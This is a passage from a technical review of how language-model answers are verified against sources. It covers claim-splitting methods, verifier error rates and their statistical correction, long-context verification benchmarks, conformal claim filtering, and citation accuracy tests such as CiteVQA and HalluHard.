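| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 87.4% |
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 56.1% |

About 11% of the claims DnD extracted did not follow from the answer. A verifier could mark such a claim as unsupported, and the splitter's error would then count against the answering model. VeriScore's claims were almost always faithful to the answer, but they left out 44% of the answer's checkable details, so an invented figure among those details would go unnoticed.

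Claimify has a narrower gap of the same kind. If a sentence has more than one plausible meaning and the context does not settle which is right, Claimify discards the whole sentence, even if part of it is clear. This avoids checking a claim that the answer may not have made, but an invented deposit in an ambiguous sentence would go unchecked.

GPT-4o split the answers into claims and also did most of the grading, which could favour its own style of claim. Metropolitansky and Larson judged by hand whether 80 claims followed from the answers, and disagreed with GPT-4o on five. Errors at that rate could obscure the small differences in the third column but not the large ones in the fourth.

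The Claimify paper tested for missing context by writing a fuller version of each claim where possible, searching the web separately for both versions, and comparing the verdicts. Between 11.5% and 13.5% of claims got a different verdict in the fuller version, depending on the splitting method and the search engine. In most of these cases, the evidence supported the short claim but not the full one, so checking only the short claim would hide an error. Some of the disagreement may be search noise, because a longer claim leads to different search results even when the added words don't matter. Claimify's advantage over the other methods was at most about two percentage points.

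A claim can also be supported for the wrong reason. In one of their examples, a sentence calls Miller the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies. A splitter might reduce this to "Miller has been described as an architect", which a page about a building architect named Miller would support. The shortened claim, like the one about the nameless lease, lacks the words needed to find the right evidence.

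In *CREDENCE*, Tran, Mai and Le (2026) try to repair such claims with fixed rules. They split a sentence about Albert Einstein into one claim about special relativity and a second that begins "He received the Nobel Prize". Their program replaces the pronoun with Einstein's name. It also looks for missing names, dates and amounts, since losing just one can reverse a verdict.

One of their measures, the entity preservation rate, counts a name as preserved if it appears in any of the claims. The Einstein example therefore gets a perfect score before the repair, although nobody could check the second claim on its own. A separate check for pronouns catches the problem. Testers should inspect a splitter's claims one at a time, because a score for the whole set can hide this kind of loss.

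### When splitting helps and when it hurts

In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) tested whether splitting a claim into parts makes the verdict more accurate. They split 399 complex rumours posted on Twitter during breaking news into 1,169 parts. Annotators gave each part a verdict and marked the passages in news articles that justified it. Qwen3-14B then judged whether each complete rumour was true or false.

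The table gives F1 scores averaged over true and false rumours, where 1 is perfect.

| What the model received | F1 |
|---|---|
| Whole rumour with all the evidence | 0.564 |
| Parts with correct verdicts, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.587 |
| Parts with correct verdicts and their own evidence | 0.627 |
| Parts with their own evidence but no verdicts | 0.549 |
| Parts with Qwen's verdicts and their own evidence | 0.596 |
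| Parts with Qwen's verdicts, all the evidence repeated for each | 0.434 |

Akhter and colleagues conclude that splitting helps only when each part has its own evidence and a reliable verdict. The model scored 0.627 when it was given the correct verdict on every part, which a user would not have. When it was given the parts and their matched evidence without verdicts, it scored slightly lower than with the unsplit rumour. With Qwen's own verdicts, the score was 0.596, which is not clearly better than 0.564 because it varied by about 0.036 between runs and seems to come from a smaller test set.

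The evidence that splitting can do harm is stronger. F1 fell to 0.434 when Qwen's verdicts accompanied repeated evidence. On MMM-Fact, a second collection of claims, giving the model unlabelled parts and repeating all the evidence lowered F1 from 0.755 to 0.688. A third collection, about COVID-19, showed no clear change.

The paper also recommends verifiers that mark uncertain parts as unverified instead of risking a wrong verdict, but its own results give little support for this. With matched evidence, a more cautious model left 35% of the parts unverified and had a final score of 0.584, while Qwen left 16% unverified and scored 0.596.

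The goal in these experiments was a single verdict on a whole rumour. Someone checking an answer about a lease may prefer to know which detail lacks support, even if the overall verdict is somewhat worse.

*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) keeps most sentences whole. Its program finds the names and other entities in a sentence and links the pairs that the sentence connects. If these links join all the entities into one network and no two entities are more than three links apart, the verifier checks the sentence as a unit. Otherwise it checks each link separately, with the full sentence still available. It writes new claims and searches again only for links that it cannot settle. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, about 63% of sentences stayed whole.

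For a fair comparison with methods that split every sentence, Wang and colleagues scored 2,468 sentences that all the methods had covered. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on supported and unsupported sentences, was 73.8% for ElementCheck and 74.4% for VeriScore, a difference small enough to be chance. When the methods also had to distinguish contradicted sentences from those without enough evidence, ElementCheck did better, with 57.1% against 51.8%. Splitting every sentence was therefore unnecessary for judging only whether these sentences were supported, and it took more model calls, with 45 per answer for VeriScore compared with 26 for ElementCheck.

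The network itself seems to contribute little. Balanced accuracy fell by less than one point when the researchers instead used sentence length, number of entities or random selection to choose the same share of sentences for closer checking.

The second search mattered much more, raising the share of unsupported sentences that GPT-4o-mini caught from 16% to 52%. The share of supported sentences that the model wrongly flagged also rose, from 5% to 11%. Those searches covered the open web, so the gain may be smaller when the source is a single document.

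### How errors accumulate over steps and claims

A verifier can only catch an invented detail that the splitter has passed on. Claimify covered 87.6% of checkable details, and GPT-4o-mini with ElementCheck flagged 56.1% of unsupported sentences. If a pipeline had both rates and the errors were independent, it would catch 0.876 × 0.561, or about 49%, of invented details. With VeriScore's coverage, which was also 56.1%, in place of Claimify's, it would catch about 31%. The rates come from different studies, so these products only illustrate how quickly losses accumulate.

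False alarms accumulate too if one bad claim is enough to flag an answer. Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, follow this rule. A small language model splits the answer, and a classifier compares each claim with up to 31 overlapping pieces of the source. For each piece, the classifier estimates the probability that the text supports the claim and the probability that it contradicts it. The claim's score is

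highest probability of support − highest probability of contradiction.

A score of zero or less for any claim flags the whole answer.

Their worked example uses illustrative probabilities and concerns a city's plan to extend a light-rail line. The claim that the mayor opposed the plan scores 0.18 − 0.86 = −0.68, because the source describes her defending it. The claim that the new stations will have underground parking, which the source never mentions, scores 0.06 − 0.21 = −0.15. Both scores are negative, so a reader needs the separate probabilities to tell the contradicted claim from the invented one.

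On a set of news summaries, the method caught 96.1% of unfaithful summaries when Gemma-2-9B split the answers, and 64.3% of the summaries it flagged were unfaithful. When the same classifier judged each summary whole, it caught only 51.7%, but 83.3% of its flags were correct. Oukelmoun and colleagues acknowledge that the difference cannot be credited to splitting the answer alone, because the second test also left the source in one piece. They report results at only one threshold, and the whole-summary check might have caught more at a lower one. They also did not compare their method with *MiniCheck*.

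The number of claims matters a great deal under this rule. If a verifier wrongly flags 5% of supported claims, and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags a faultless answer with *n* claims is

1 − 0.95^*n*.

That is 34% at 8.1 claims and 69% at 22.9, the two averages that Magomere and colleagues found. Their accuracy results fit this pattern. They counted a sentence as supported only if the verifier supported all of its claims. On single sentences from ChatGPT, a Llama model with the VeriScore prompt produced 2.9 claims per sentence, and the final verdicts had an F1 score of 82.8%. With the FActScore prompt, it produced 11.1 claims per sentence, and F1 was 73.7%. The prompts also differ in what they select, so the number of claims may not explain the whole gap.

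### Correcting a fabrication rate for verifier errors

Suppose a tester asks absent-fact questions and has a verifier flag each reply that contains an unsupported claim. Let *F* be the true fabrication rate, *a* the share of correct abstentions that the verifier wrongly flags, and *m* the share of fabricated answers that it misses. The measured rate *M* is then

*M* = *F* × (1 − *m*) + (1 − *F*) × *a*.

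Wang and colleagues provide realistic error rates. GPT-4o-mini wrongly flagged 13.5% of supported sentences and missed 43.9% of unsupported ones. GPT-5.1 was stricter, wrongly flagging 33.0% of supported sentences and missing 20.2% of unsupported ones. Applying these error rates to replies gives the measured rates below.

| True fabrication rate | Measured with GPT-4o-mini | Measured with GPT-5.1 |
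|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15.6% | 35.3% |
| 20% | 22.0% | 42.4% |
| 40% | 30.5% | 51.7% |

When fabrication is rare, most of the claims a verifier flags are false alarms. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, false alarms and misses cancel out at a true fabrication rate of about 23%, and above that the measured rate is too low. These errors also make differences look smaller. If a model's true rate rose by 10 points between a short input and a long one, the rate measured with GPT-4o-mini would rise by only about 4 points.

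A tester who knows the error rates can reverse the calculation:

*F* = (*M* − *a*) ÷ (1 − *m* − *a*).

For a measured rate of 22.0% with GPT-4o-mini, this gives a corrected rate of (0.220 − 0.135) ÷ (1 − 0.439 − 0.135) = 0.20, or 20%. To estimate *a* and *m*, people have to check a sample of replies that includes some the verifier did not flag, because checking only the flagged ones would reveal false alarms but no misses.

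The correction removes bias but makes the estimate less precise. If the 22.0% comes from 1,000 independent replies, its standard error is 1.3 points, and dividing by 0.426 raises that to 3.1 points. If the tester estimated the error rates from 200 hand-checked replies, 40 of them fabricated, the total standard error is about 7 points, and the 95% interval for the true rate runs from roughly 6% to 34%. Most of that uncertainty comes from the hand-checked sample, so checking more replies by hand would narrow the interval more than asking more questions.

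The verifier's error rates must also apply to the answers being tested, and results from Min and colleagues show that these rates can vary between answering models. If the rates are fixed, the verifier's estimate of the share of supported claims should rise in proportion to the rise in the true share. From InstructGPT to ChatGPT, the true share rose by 15.8 points and the LLaMA method's estimate by 17.6. From ChatGPT to PerplexityAI, the true share rose by 13.2 points but the estimate by only 2.9. Error rates measured on one model's answers would therefore have given the wrong correction for another's.

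The verifier's error rate may also change with input length. If longer sources contain more passages that seem to support an invented answer, the verifier will miss more fabrications. A tester who measured its errors only on short sources would then underestimate any rise in fabrication with length. Checking a sample of answers by hand at each length would avoid this problem.

Correct abstentions can cause false alarms. When an answer correctly states that "The lease does not mention a pet deposit", no clause in the lease supports it directly, so a verifier that looks for a supporting passage may mark it as not found. It is safer to identify abstentions first and check only the replies that give a specific answer.

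### Omissions and misleading combinations

A verifier checks only the claims in an answer, so a missing fact does not lower the share of claims that are supported. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England. It says that she was excluded from the succession when her father's marriage was annulled, and that she was queen, but leaves out how she regained her place in the line. The share of supported claims is high despite this important omission. A list of needed facts could expose the gap, but only if the list includes the missing fact.

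An omission can also make the remaining claims misleading. Suppose Mara Voss's lease sets her rent at $2,400 a month for the first year and $2,900 for the second. A clause in the lease supports the answer "Mara Voss's rent is $2,400 a month", but a reader who used that figure to budget for the second year would be $500 a month short.

Splitting an answer into claims can hide an error. "The landlord ended the lease because Mara Voss missed a payment" may become two claims, that the landlord ended the lease and that she missed a payment. If the source says that she missed a payment but that the landlord ended the lease to renovate the building, it supports both claims, and the false reason is never checked. Magomere and colleagues try to prevent this by having the splitter list relations such as cause, time and negation before it writes the claims.

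That step helps only when the answer states the relation. From "Mara Voss missed a payment in April. The landlord ended her lease in June", many readers will wrongly conclude that the landlord ended the lease because of the missed payment, even though the text never says "because". Both sentences are true, and a splitter has no causal claim to extract. To catch the error, the verifier would have to read the sentences together and identify what a reader would conclude from them.

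## When the source is too long for the verifier

A verifier can process only a limited amount of text, and like the model whose answer it checks, it may make more mistakes as the text grows. Testers can split the source into chunks, search it for a few relevant passages or give the verifier everything, and each method tends to produce different errors. Verifiers did poorly on whole novels in 2024. The best one in a 2026 test had a balanced accuracy of 83% at 100,000 tokens, although that test judged whole summaries rather than single claims. Filtering out doubtful claims makes answers more reliable, but in one study, filtering to a 95% reliability target removed at least half of the true claims.

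### Chunks, searches and whole sources

Suppose the claim is that Mara Voss's lease sets a $500 pet deposit, and the source is an archive of 200,000 tokens.

With the chunk method, the verifier estimates the probability that each chunk supports the claim and keeps the highest. *VeriTrail* (2025), which tests verifiers on full books, describes one verifier that uses chunks of about 350 tokens and another that uses chunks of about 32,000. The archive would yield about 570 small chunks or seven large ones.

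Small chunks can split the evidence for a claim. If page one of a lease names the tenant, Mara Voss, and page ten sets "the deposit" without naming her, no 350-token chunk connects her with the amount, and a true claim about her deposit looks unsupported. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) uses overlapping chunks to keep adjacent sentences together. If no chunk supports a claim, it treats that result as provisional and checks the claim against the full context. This second check matters when the relevant sentences are pages apart, because the overlap is too short to join them.

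Keeping only the best match also lets chance matches accumulate, as they do with distractors. If each chunk had an independent 0.1% chance of falsely supporting an invented claim, at least one of 570 chunks would do so about 43% of the time. *Halo* (2026), a system for answering questions about long documents, gives a typical example of a near match, in which a table shows earnings for 2021–22 but the question is about 2022–23.

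Chance matches can also count against true claims. Oukelmoun and colleagues' scoring rule can take the evidence for and against a claim from different chunks, so another tenant's lease might seem to contradict a correct statement about Mara Voss. Their limit of 31 chunks reduces this risk, but the smallest chunk is a sixteenth of the source, or 12,500 tokens in this archive.

The search method passes only the most promising chunks to the verifier. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) uses chunks of 15 sentences, discards those below a similarity cut-off and keeps the best five. If the search misses the relevant clause, the verifier will reject a true claim. Searching doesn't prevent chance matches either, because it selects the passages that most resemble the claim. In this system, if a small classifier is more than 99% confident that a passage supports the claim, the claim is accepted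 without a second check, so a convincing pet clause from the wrong lease could count as support.

Giving the verifier the whole source avoids cutting or searching it, but the source may not fit. *VeriTrail* includes a collection of 1,479 news articles, too many for GPT-4.1 Mini's context window of about a million tokens. For each claim, the researchers shuffled the articles and supplied as many as fitted, typically about 80%. If only one article contained evidence about a claim, the verifier would therefore not receive that article about one time in five.

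### Readers who already knew the books

People also find long sources hard to check. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) reports that finding the relevant passages took its annotators more time than any other part of the work. For *FABLES* (2024), Kim, Chang and colleagues reduced that burden by hiring 14 people who had already read novels published in 2023 or 2024. The recent dates also made it less likely that the models had seen the books in training.

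Five models summarised 26 books averaging 121,000 tokens. GPT-4 split the summaries into 3,158 claims, and readers judged whether each was faithful to the book, quoting evidence where they could. Checking five summaries of one book took about 11 hours and cost $200. The readers rated 91% of Claude 3 Opus's claims as faithful, compared with 69% to 78% for the other models.

Kim and colleagues then tested automatic verifiers on 723 claims about seven of the shorter books. The readers had marked 69 of these claims as unfaithful. The table shows F1 scores for finding those 69.

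| Verifier and evidence | F1 on unfaithful claims |
|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo, no evidence | 0.167 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, five passages from a keyword search | 0.249 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, the readers' quotations | 0.259 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, whole book | 0.386 |
| Claude 3 Opus, whole book | 0.582 |

A verifier that flagged every claim would score 0.17, so search was only slightly better than no checking. The five passages contained at most 1,280 tokens, about 1% of an average book. Even the readers' own quotations helped little, probably because they were short and lacked context.

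Half of the unfaithful claims that Kim and colleagues analysed required indirect reasoning to refute. One reader rejected a claim that meeting a rival made a character feel admiration, because nothing in the book showed any. No single passage can prove such an absence, so reading the whole book helps with this kind of claim. The test was easier than real checking in one respect, because it left out claims that the readers considered partly supported or impossible to verify.

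### How newer verifiers handle novels

*LongNovel* (2026) tests verifiers on 600 summaries of Chinese and English novels, half of which contain errors. The verifier reads the source and the summary, then rates their consistency from 0 to 5. A score below 3 counts as reporting an error. The table shows balanced accuracy in percent, where guessing would give 50%.

| Verifier | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 | 64,000 | 100,000 |
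|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.5 | 66.5 | 68.0 | 67.0 |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 75.5 | 73.5 | 68.0 | 67.0 |
| GPT-5.2-chat | 78.5 | 77.0 | 81.0 | 74.0 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 78.5 | 81.0 | 83.0 | 83.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.8 | 60.8 | 53.3 | 48.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained for the task | 77.3 | 77.0 | 80.0 | 76.0 |

The paper concludes that performance declines with length, but DeepSeek-v4-flash's performance did not decline, and training removed most of the decline for Qwen3-8B. There were only 100 summaries at 100,000 tokens, so the 95% interval for DeepSeek-v4-flash at that length is wide, from 75% to 90%. Claude's loss of 8.5 points is about 1.5 times its standard error, which is weak evidence of a real decline.

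The evidence is stronger for DeepSeek-v3, which caught 58% of the faulty summaries at 16,000 tokens and 36% at 100,000. Over the same range, its false-alarm rate fell from 7% to 2%. The drop in detection fits the concern that verifiers miss more errors in longer sources. However, the summaries of longer texts were also longer, and the mix of errors changed, so source length may not be the only cause.

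Detection also depends on the type of error. GPT-5.2-chat identified 83% of wrong numbers but only 36% of cases where a summary put events in the wrong order. The prompt's layout can matter as much as the model. Claude's balanced accuracy at 100,000 tokens fell from 67% to 48% when the summary came before the novel instead of after it.

*LongNovel* also tests a method that splits a summary into short pieces and checks each against a matching region of the novel. If a piece fails, the verifier checks it again against the whole text, and the summary is marked unfaithful if any failure is confirmed. At 64,000 tokens, this method raised GPT-5.2-chat's balanced accuracy from 81% to 83%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. DeepSeek-v3 fell to 51% because it wrongly flagged 84% of the faithful summaries, up from 2% when it judged each summary as a whole. A false-alarm rate of 5% per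 piece would be enough to flag 84% of faithful summaries if each had 36 pieces. The experiment provides little evidence about narrow searches, since the average call still included more than half of the novel.

Lee, Deng and colleagues are more optimistic in *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs*, reporting over 90% agreement between their automatic evaluation of book-length comprehension and expert judgment. But agreement is a poor measure of error detection when errors are rare. A verifier that called all 723 *FABLES* claims faithful would agree with the readers 90% of the time.

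### Extending a small encoder to 32,000 tokens

Large language models are slow and expensive verifiers. Encoders are usually much smaller and label text instead of writing it, but many accept only short inputs. In *Fast and Faithful*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) extended one encoder's input limit from about 8,000 tokens to 32,000.

The starting model was ModernBERT-base, which has 149 million parameters. It represents a token's position as a set of rotations, and attention between two tokens depends on the difference between their rotations. Slowing some of the rotations by a factor of four makes longer distances resemble those in its training data.

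The model then needed training on long texts. Encoders usually learn by guessing masked words, but nearby words often reveal the answer, and the model became worse at using distant ones. Liu, He and colleagues therefore masked words in the second half of a text that had already appeared in the first half, so that distant context would help the model guess them. They also penalised changes to the parameters that mattered most to the original model.

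The finished detector reads the source, the question and the answer together and labels each token of the answer as supported or unsupported. It needs no splitter, so it avoids splitting errors.

To test the new detector, the researchers took stories, articles and government reports of 8,000 to 24,000 tokens. A language model wrote responses, and the researchers used a prompt to insert false details into half of them. On the resulting 337 examples, which averaged about 17,500 tokens, the new detector had a recall of 0.55 and an F1 score of 0.50. A detector limited to 8,000 tokens, which had to cut off part of the input in 95% of the examples, had a recall of 0.06 and an F1 score of 0.10.

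The improvement is large, but the new detector still missed 45% of the inserted errors. Its F1 and recall imply a precision of about 46%, so more than half of its flags were false alarms.

The truncated detector's recall is also surprisingly low. An invented detail has no support anywhere in the document, so removing half of it should not make the detail look supported. Truncation should mostly cause false alarms about true statements, and hide an error only when the missing part contradicts it. Perhaps the older detector labels almost everything as supported when the input is long. Running the new detector on the truncated texts would show how much of the gain comes from the longer window. The paper argues that chunking fails on real documents, but it does not test a chunked verifier.

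The encoder also may not use its full window well. In a controlled test in the same paper, it could reliably retrieve a word from about 2,000 tokens away, but struggled at 4,000 or more. The answer comes after the source in the detector's input, so much of a 17,500-token document is more than 4,000 tokens from the answer.

The new detector did worse than an existing 8,000-token detector on a standard test with short documents of up to 2,632 tokens. Its token-level F1 was 0.53, compared with 0.62 for the existing detector. The scores for whole answers were closer, at 77.0% and 79.2%.

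The main advantage is speed. On one AMD data-centre chip, the detector took about 11 milliseconds per example at 8,000 tokens, 32 at 16,000 and 63 at 24,000. Stopping after 16 of its 22 layers reduced the time at 24,000 tokens to 47 milliseconds and kept 97% of the full model's F1 on a validation set.

### Encoding the chunks separately

Liu, Halder and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Long Context Hallucination Detection*, kept the encoder's short window and changed how it combines chunks. Their detector works in four steps:

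1. It cuts the source into up to 32 chunks and the answer into up to eight, with 256 tokens in each.
2. An encoder, RoBERTa-large, turns each chunk into a list of numbers that represents its content.
3. An attention layer compares these lists, so information from different chunks can be combined.
4. A final layer decides whether the answer contains an error.

This design can in principle connect a tenant's name in one chunk with a deposit in another, which a best-match rule can't do. But each list compresses 256 tokens, so an exact amount could get lost.

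The researchers tested it on summaries of book chapters. GPT-4o had altered about half of the summaries, either by adding an invented sentence or by rewriting a sentence to contradict the original. The chapters averaged 5,101 tokens, less than a sixth of RIKER's shortest input. The table gives the results on 950 examples, in percent except for speed.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | Balanced accuracy | Examples per second |
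|---|---|---|---|---|
| New detector | 54.5 | 73.2 | 67.2 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini, one prompt | 53.1 | 78.7 | 57.4 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini, claim by claim | 52.1 | 51.2 | 54.0 | 0.15 |

The new detector was about 24 times as fast as a single prompt to GPT-4o-mini, though it ran on eight processors and GPT-4o-mini's speed depended on OpenAI's servers. Its accuracy is less certain. Its precision was 54.5%, but flagging every summary would have given 52%, because 52% of the test summaries contained errors. With that share of errors, the detector's precision and recall imply a balanced accuracy of about 54%, not the reported 67%. If 54% is correct, the detector is only slightly better than guessing. The reported figures for GPT-4o-mini are similarly inconsistent.

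Liu, Halder and colleagues suggest that claim-by-claim checking may work poorly on long inputs, because its balanced accuracy was 3.4 points lower than that of a single prompt to the same model. The difference is modest, and one wrongly flagged claim may be enough to have a whole summary marked as wrong. The result therefore does not show that checking claims separately is a bad way to locate an error.

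### Do inserted errors resemble real ones?

A tester who inserts an error knows where it is, much like one who plants a fact. But the insertion can leave clues that a verifier could use without reading the source. In one of Liu, Halder and colleagues' examples, the original summary called mercenary armies useless. The altered version calls them essential but then says mercenaries are unreliable, so a reader can spot the contradiction from the summary alone.

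The researchers did not check the altered summaries by hand. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a text is more predictable to a language model, and it fell slightly from 18.5 to 18.3. This suggests that the alterations read smoothly, but it is not evidence that they resemble the errors models make unprompted or that every original summary was faithful.

The errors in *FABLES* arose naturally, and many concerned a character's state of mind or a relationship. Zhong and Litman (2025), in *A Tale of Evaluating Factual Consistency*, found that advanced verifiers caught more errors in older summaries but struggled with false alarms and fine-grained errors. If newer models make subtler mistakes, a verifier that catches blunt contradictions may still miss them.

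*LongNovel* includes both natural and inserted errors. Three language models wrote some of the summaries, and other models judged which had errors. Models created the rest of the faulty summaries by inserting errors into summaries written by people. Two people checked 204 of the 600 test summaries. The counts imply that summaries with inserted errors make up about half of the faulty summaries at 16,000 tokens and 40% at 100,000.

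The training results are weak evidence that the two kinds of error differ. Training Qwen3-8B only on model-written summaries raised its balanced accuracy at 16,000 tokens from 56.8% to 57.7%, while adding the human-written summaries and their altered versions raised it to 77.3%. At 100,000 tokens, the same addition raised it only from 71.0% to 76.0%. The model may have learned to recognise the style of inserted errors, which were also in the test. But the larger training set could also explain the gain, and the results tables don't separate the two kinds of error.

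A simple control would be to run each detector without the source. If it still found many of the inserted errors, it would be using clues in the answer. Until someone does this, scores on inserted errors probably overestimate how many real errors a detector would catch.

### Dropping claims below a calibrated score

If a verifier can't judge every claim reliably, a system can delete the doubtful ones before the user sees the answer. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) tests a way to set the cut-off for deletion so that a chosen share of answers contains no unsupported claims.

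The system splits an answer into claims and gives each one the score

highest value over all retrieved passages of (similarity of passage to question × similarity of passage to claim).

Suppose an answer has true claims scoring 0.72, 0.61 and 0.40, and an invented one scoring 0.55. Any threshold high enough to remove the invented claim also removes the true claim at 0.40.

Rehman and Yeh calculated the lowest safe threshold for each of 30 calibration answers whose claims were already labeled. With 30 answers, the usual rule is to use the highest of those thresholds for a 95% target and the 28th lowest for a 90% target. The system then applies that threshold to new answers, which don't need labels.

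The guarantee is that, on average over new questions, at least 95% of filtered answers will contain no unsupported claims. It does not promise that a particular answer is 95% likely to be right, and an empty answer counts as a success. It also depends on two assumptions:

- The new questions and answers must be exchangeable with the calibration ones, meaning roughly that they come from the same mix.
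- The calibration labels must be correct.

The second assumption is doubtful here because the same model wrote the answers and labelled the claims. The guarantee is therefore about whether Llama 3.1 8B or GPT-4o-mini labels a claim as supported.

By those labels, filtering raised the share of fully supported answers from between 56% and 76% to between 95.8% and 97.2%, slightly above the 95% target. The table shows what the filter removed, in percent. Each question set had 60 questions, and the results are averages over 100 splits into calibration and test questions.

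| Model and question set | Claims kept | Answers with any claim left | True claims lost, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 8.4 | 22.0 | 87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Natural Questions | 14.9 | 31.9 | 81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 28.2 | 51.4 | 50 |
| GPT-4o-mini, HotpotQA | 5.2 | 10.8 | 91 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Natural Questions | 4.4 | 9.7 | 91 |
| GPT-4o-mini, TriviaQA | 31.1 | 48.4 | 59 |

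Rehman and Yeh do not report the loss of true claims, so the last column is an estimate. Multiplying the share of claims kept by the share of those that are supported gives the true claims that remain. The estimate compares this result at the 95% and 80% targets. Filtering at the 80% target had already removed some true claims, so the real losses are probably larger. The same calculation for the 90% target gives minimum losses of 23% to 55%.

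Much of the reliability came from returning empty answers. For GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions, only 72% of the non-empty answers were fully supported. Raising the target from 80% to 95% lowered the share of kept claims that were supported, from 87% to 82%.

The filter probably removes so many true claims partly because its score measures whether a passage is on the same topic as a claim, not whether the passage supports it. For example, a pet clause in a neighbouring lease would give the deposit invented for Mara Voss a high score. The guarantee would still hold with a better score, and the filter could keep more true claims.

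Longer sources could also break the first assumption. The score is a maximum over passages, so adding passages can raise a claim's score but never lower it. A threshold calibrated on short sources could therefore let through more invented claims when the source is long. A careful tester would recalibrate it at each length.

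## What claim and citation checks find in current commercial models

Commercial models often answer correctly but cite the wrong part of a document, or cite a real source that doesn't support the claim. On long PDFs, the best of 20 models gave both a good answer and a good citation on 76% of questions. These tests are weak evidence of how models handle questions the document doesn't answer, because they include very few. Leaderboards that grade longer replies catch invented details, but their judge models make so many errors that small score differences between models mean little.

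### Right answers with wrong citations

*CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can show where in a document an answer comes from. It has 1,897 questions about 711 English and Chinese PDFs that average 40.6 pages. About half of the questions come with one document and the rest with several. The model must answer and, for each fact it uses, give a page number and the coordinates of a box around the paragraph, table or figure that supports it.

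The researchers hid these elements one at a time to find out which ones a question depends on. If a model could no longer answer, they counted the hidden element as crucial.

A judge model, Qwen3-VL-235B, rates each answer from 0 to 5 against a reference answer. A question counts as passed if the answer scores at least 4 and the citation meets one of two conditions:

- The judge rates the cited evidence at least 4 out of 5.
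- The boxes match at least 60% of the crucial elements. A box matches if its overlap with the element is at least half of the area that the two cover together.

| Model | Mean answer rating, out of 100 | Questions passed, % | Right pages cited, % | Crucial elements matched, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 86.1 | 76.0 | 87.9 | 66.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 84.5 | 65.4 | 91.8 | 45.4 |
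| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 59.0 | 83.4 | 31.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 71.5 | 33.7 | 69.3 | 18.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 72.3 | 22.5 | 57.8 | 11.3 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 17.5 | 49.9 | 7.7 |

One question asks for the hourly rates of two roles in each renewal year of a contract. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both gave the right rates. Gemini cited the table that contains them, but GPT-5.4 cited another price table, which gives $145 instead of $170 for the first year. A reader who checked GPT-5.4's answer against that table would conclude that the answer was wrong.

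GPT-5.4's scores of 87.1 and 59.0 are on different scales, so the 28-point difference between them can't be read as a gap in performance. The first is an average rating of about 4.4 out of 5, multiplied by 20, and the second is the share of questions passed. An answer rated 3 still adds to the first score but counts as a fail in the second.

Depending on the model, 35% to 52% of failed questions had a good answer with a citation to the wrong page or element. Imprecise boxes caused only 1% to 5% of failures, and the rest had poor answers. If GPT-5.4 falls in the 35% to 52% range, it gave a good answer with a wrong citation on roughly 14% to 21% of all questions. That is less than 28%, but still too high for a lawyer or an auditor to rely on the citations without checking them.

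A citation that points to the right page may be enough for many readers. GPT-5.4 cited 83% of the pages with crucial evidence, close to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's 88%, but it matched fewer than half as many of the specific evidence elements as Gemini did.

### What could distort the CiteVQA ranking

Some models received sharper images than others. Gemini read the PDFs directly and GPT received full-size page images, while most open-weight models received smaller ones. When Ma and colleagues halved the number of pixels for Qwen3-VL-235B, its pass rate fell from 22.5% to 11.8%, although its answer rating fell only from 72.3 to 66.8. Resolution can't explain all the differences in pass rate, because Qwen3.6-Plus also received full-size images and passed 17.5% of the questions.

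Gemini models may have had another advantage. Gemini 3 Flash helped select the evidence when the researchers built the benchmark, so its selections may have influenced what counts as a match. Human experts rated the crucial evidence 4.91 out of 5 on a sample of 200 questions, which suggests that the evidence was sound, but other passages might have supported the answers equally well. The judge can give credit for such passages, which limits the problem.

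A model could also satisfy the pass rule by drawing boxes around everything, since that would match every crucial element. *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels* (2026), which reuses the single-document questions, therefore reports precision alongside recall. About 60% of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's boxes matched some annotated evidence, compared with 26% of GPT-5.4's, so Gemini's lead did not come from drawing boxes around everything.

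Ma and colleagues did not break down their results by document length, but they shortened the input for four Qwen models. Answer ratings rose by 2 to 5 points when the models received only the pages with the evidence, and by 5 to 13 points on multi-document questions when they received only the one relevant document. These gains agree with the earlier experiments on length and distractors, though shortening the input again changed both at once. Every question has an answer, so none of these results is a fabrication rate.

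### Real sources that do not support the claim

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) examines citations in conversations. Each conversation starts with one of 950 questions on law, research, medicine or programming, and another model writes two follow-up questions. Except in programming, the tested model must cite a source for each factual claim. The model can search the web in some versions but is given no documents, so the results cannot show how well it reads a long text that a user supplies.

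A judge based on GPT-5-mini extracts claims from the replies, searches for the cited sources and reads their text, including PDFs. It checks whether each source exists as cited and whether it fully supports the claim. A claim counts as hallucinated if it fails either check.

On research questions, web search cut Claude Opus 4.5's rate of faulty references from 38.6% to 7.0%, and its rate of unsupported content from 83.9% to 29.5%. Even with search, the rate of unsupported content was about four times the rate of faulty references.

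The two rates overlap because a claim with an invented source usually fails both checks. Subtracting the faulty-reference rate from the total hallucination rate gives the share of claims whose source was real but did not support them.

| Model | Faulty reference, % | Real source, unsupported claim, % | Supported claim, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6 | 45.4 | 16.0 |
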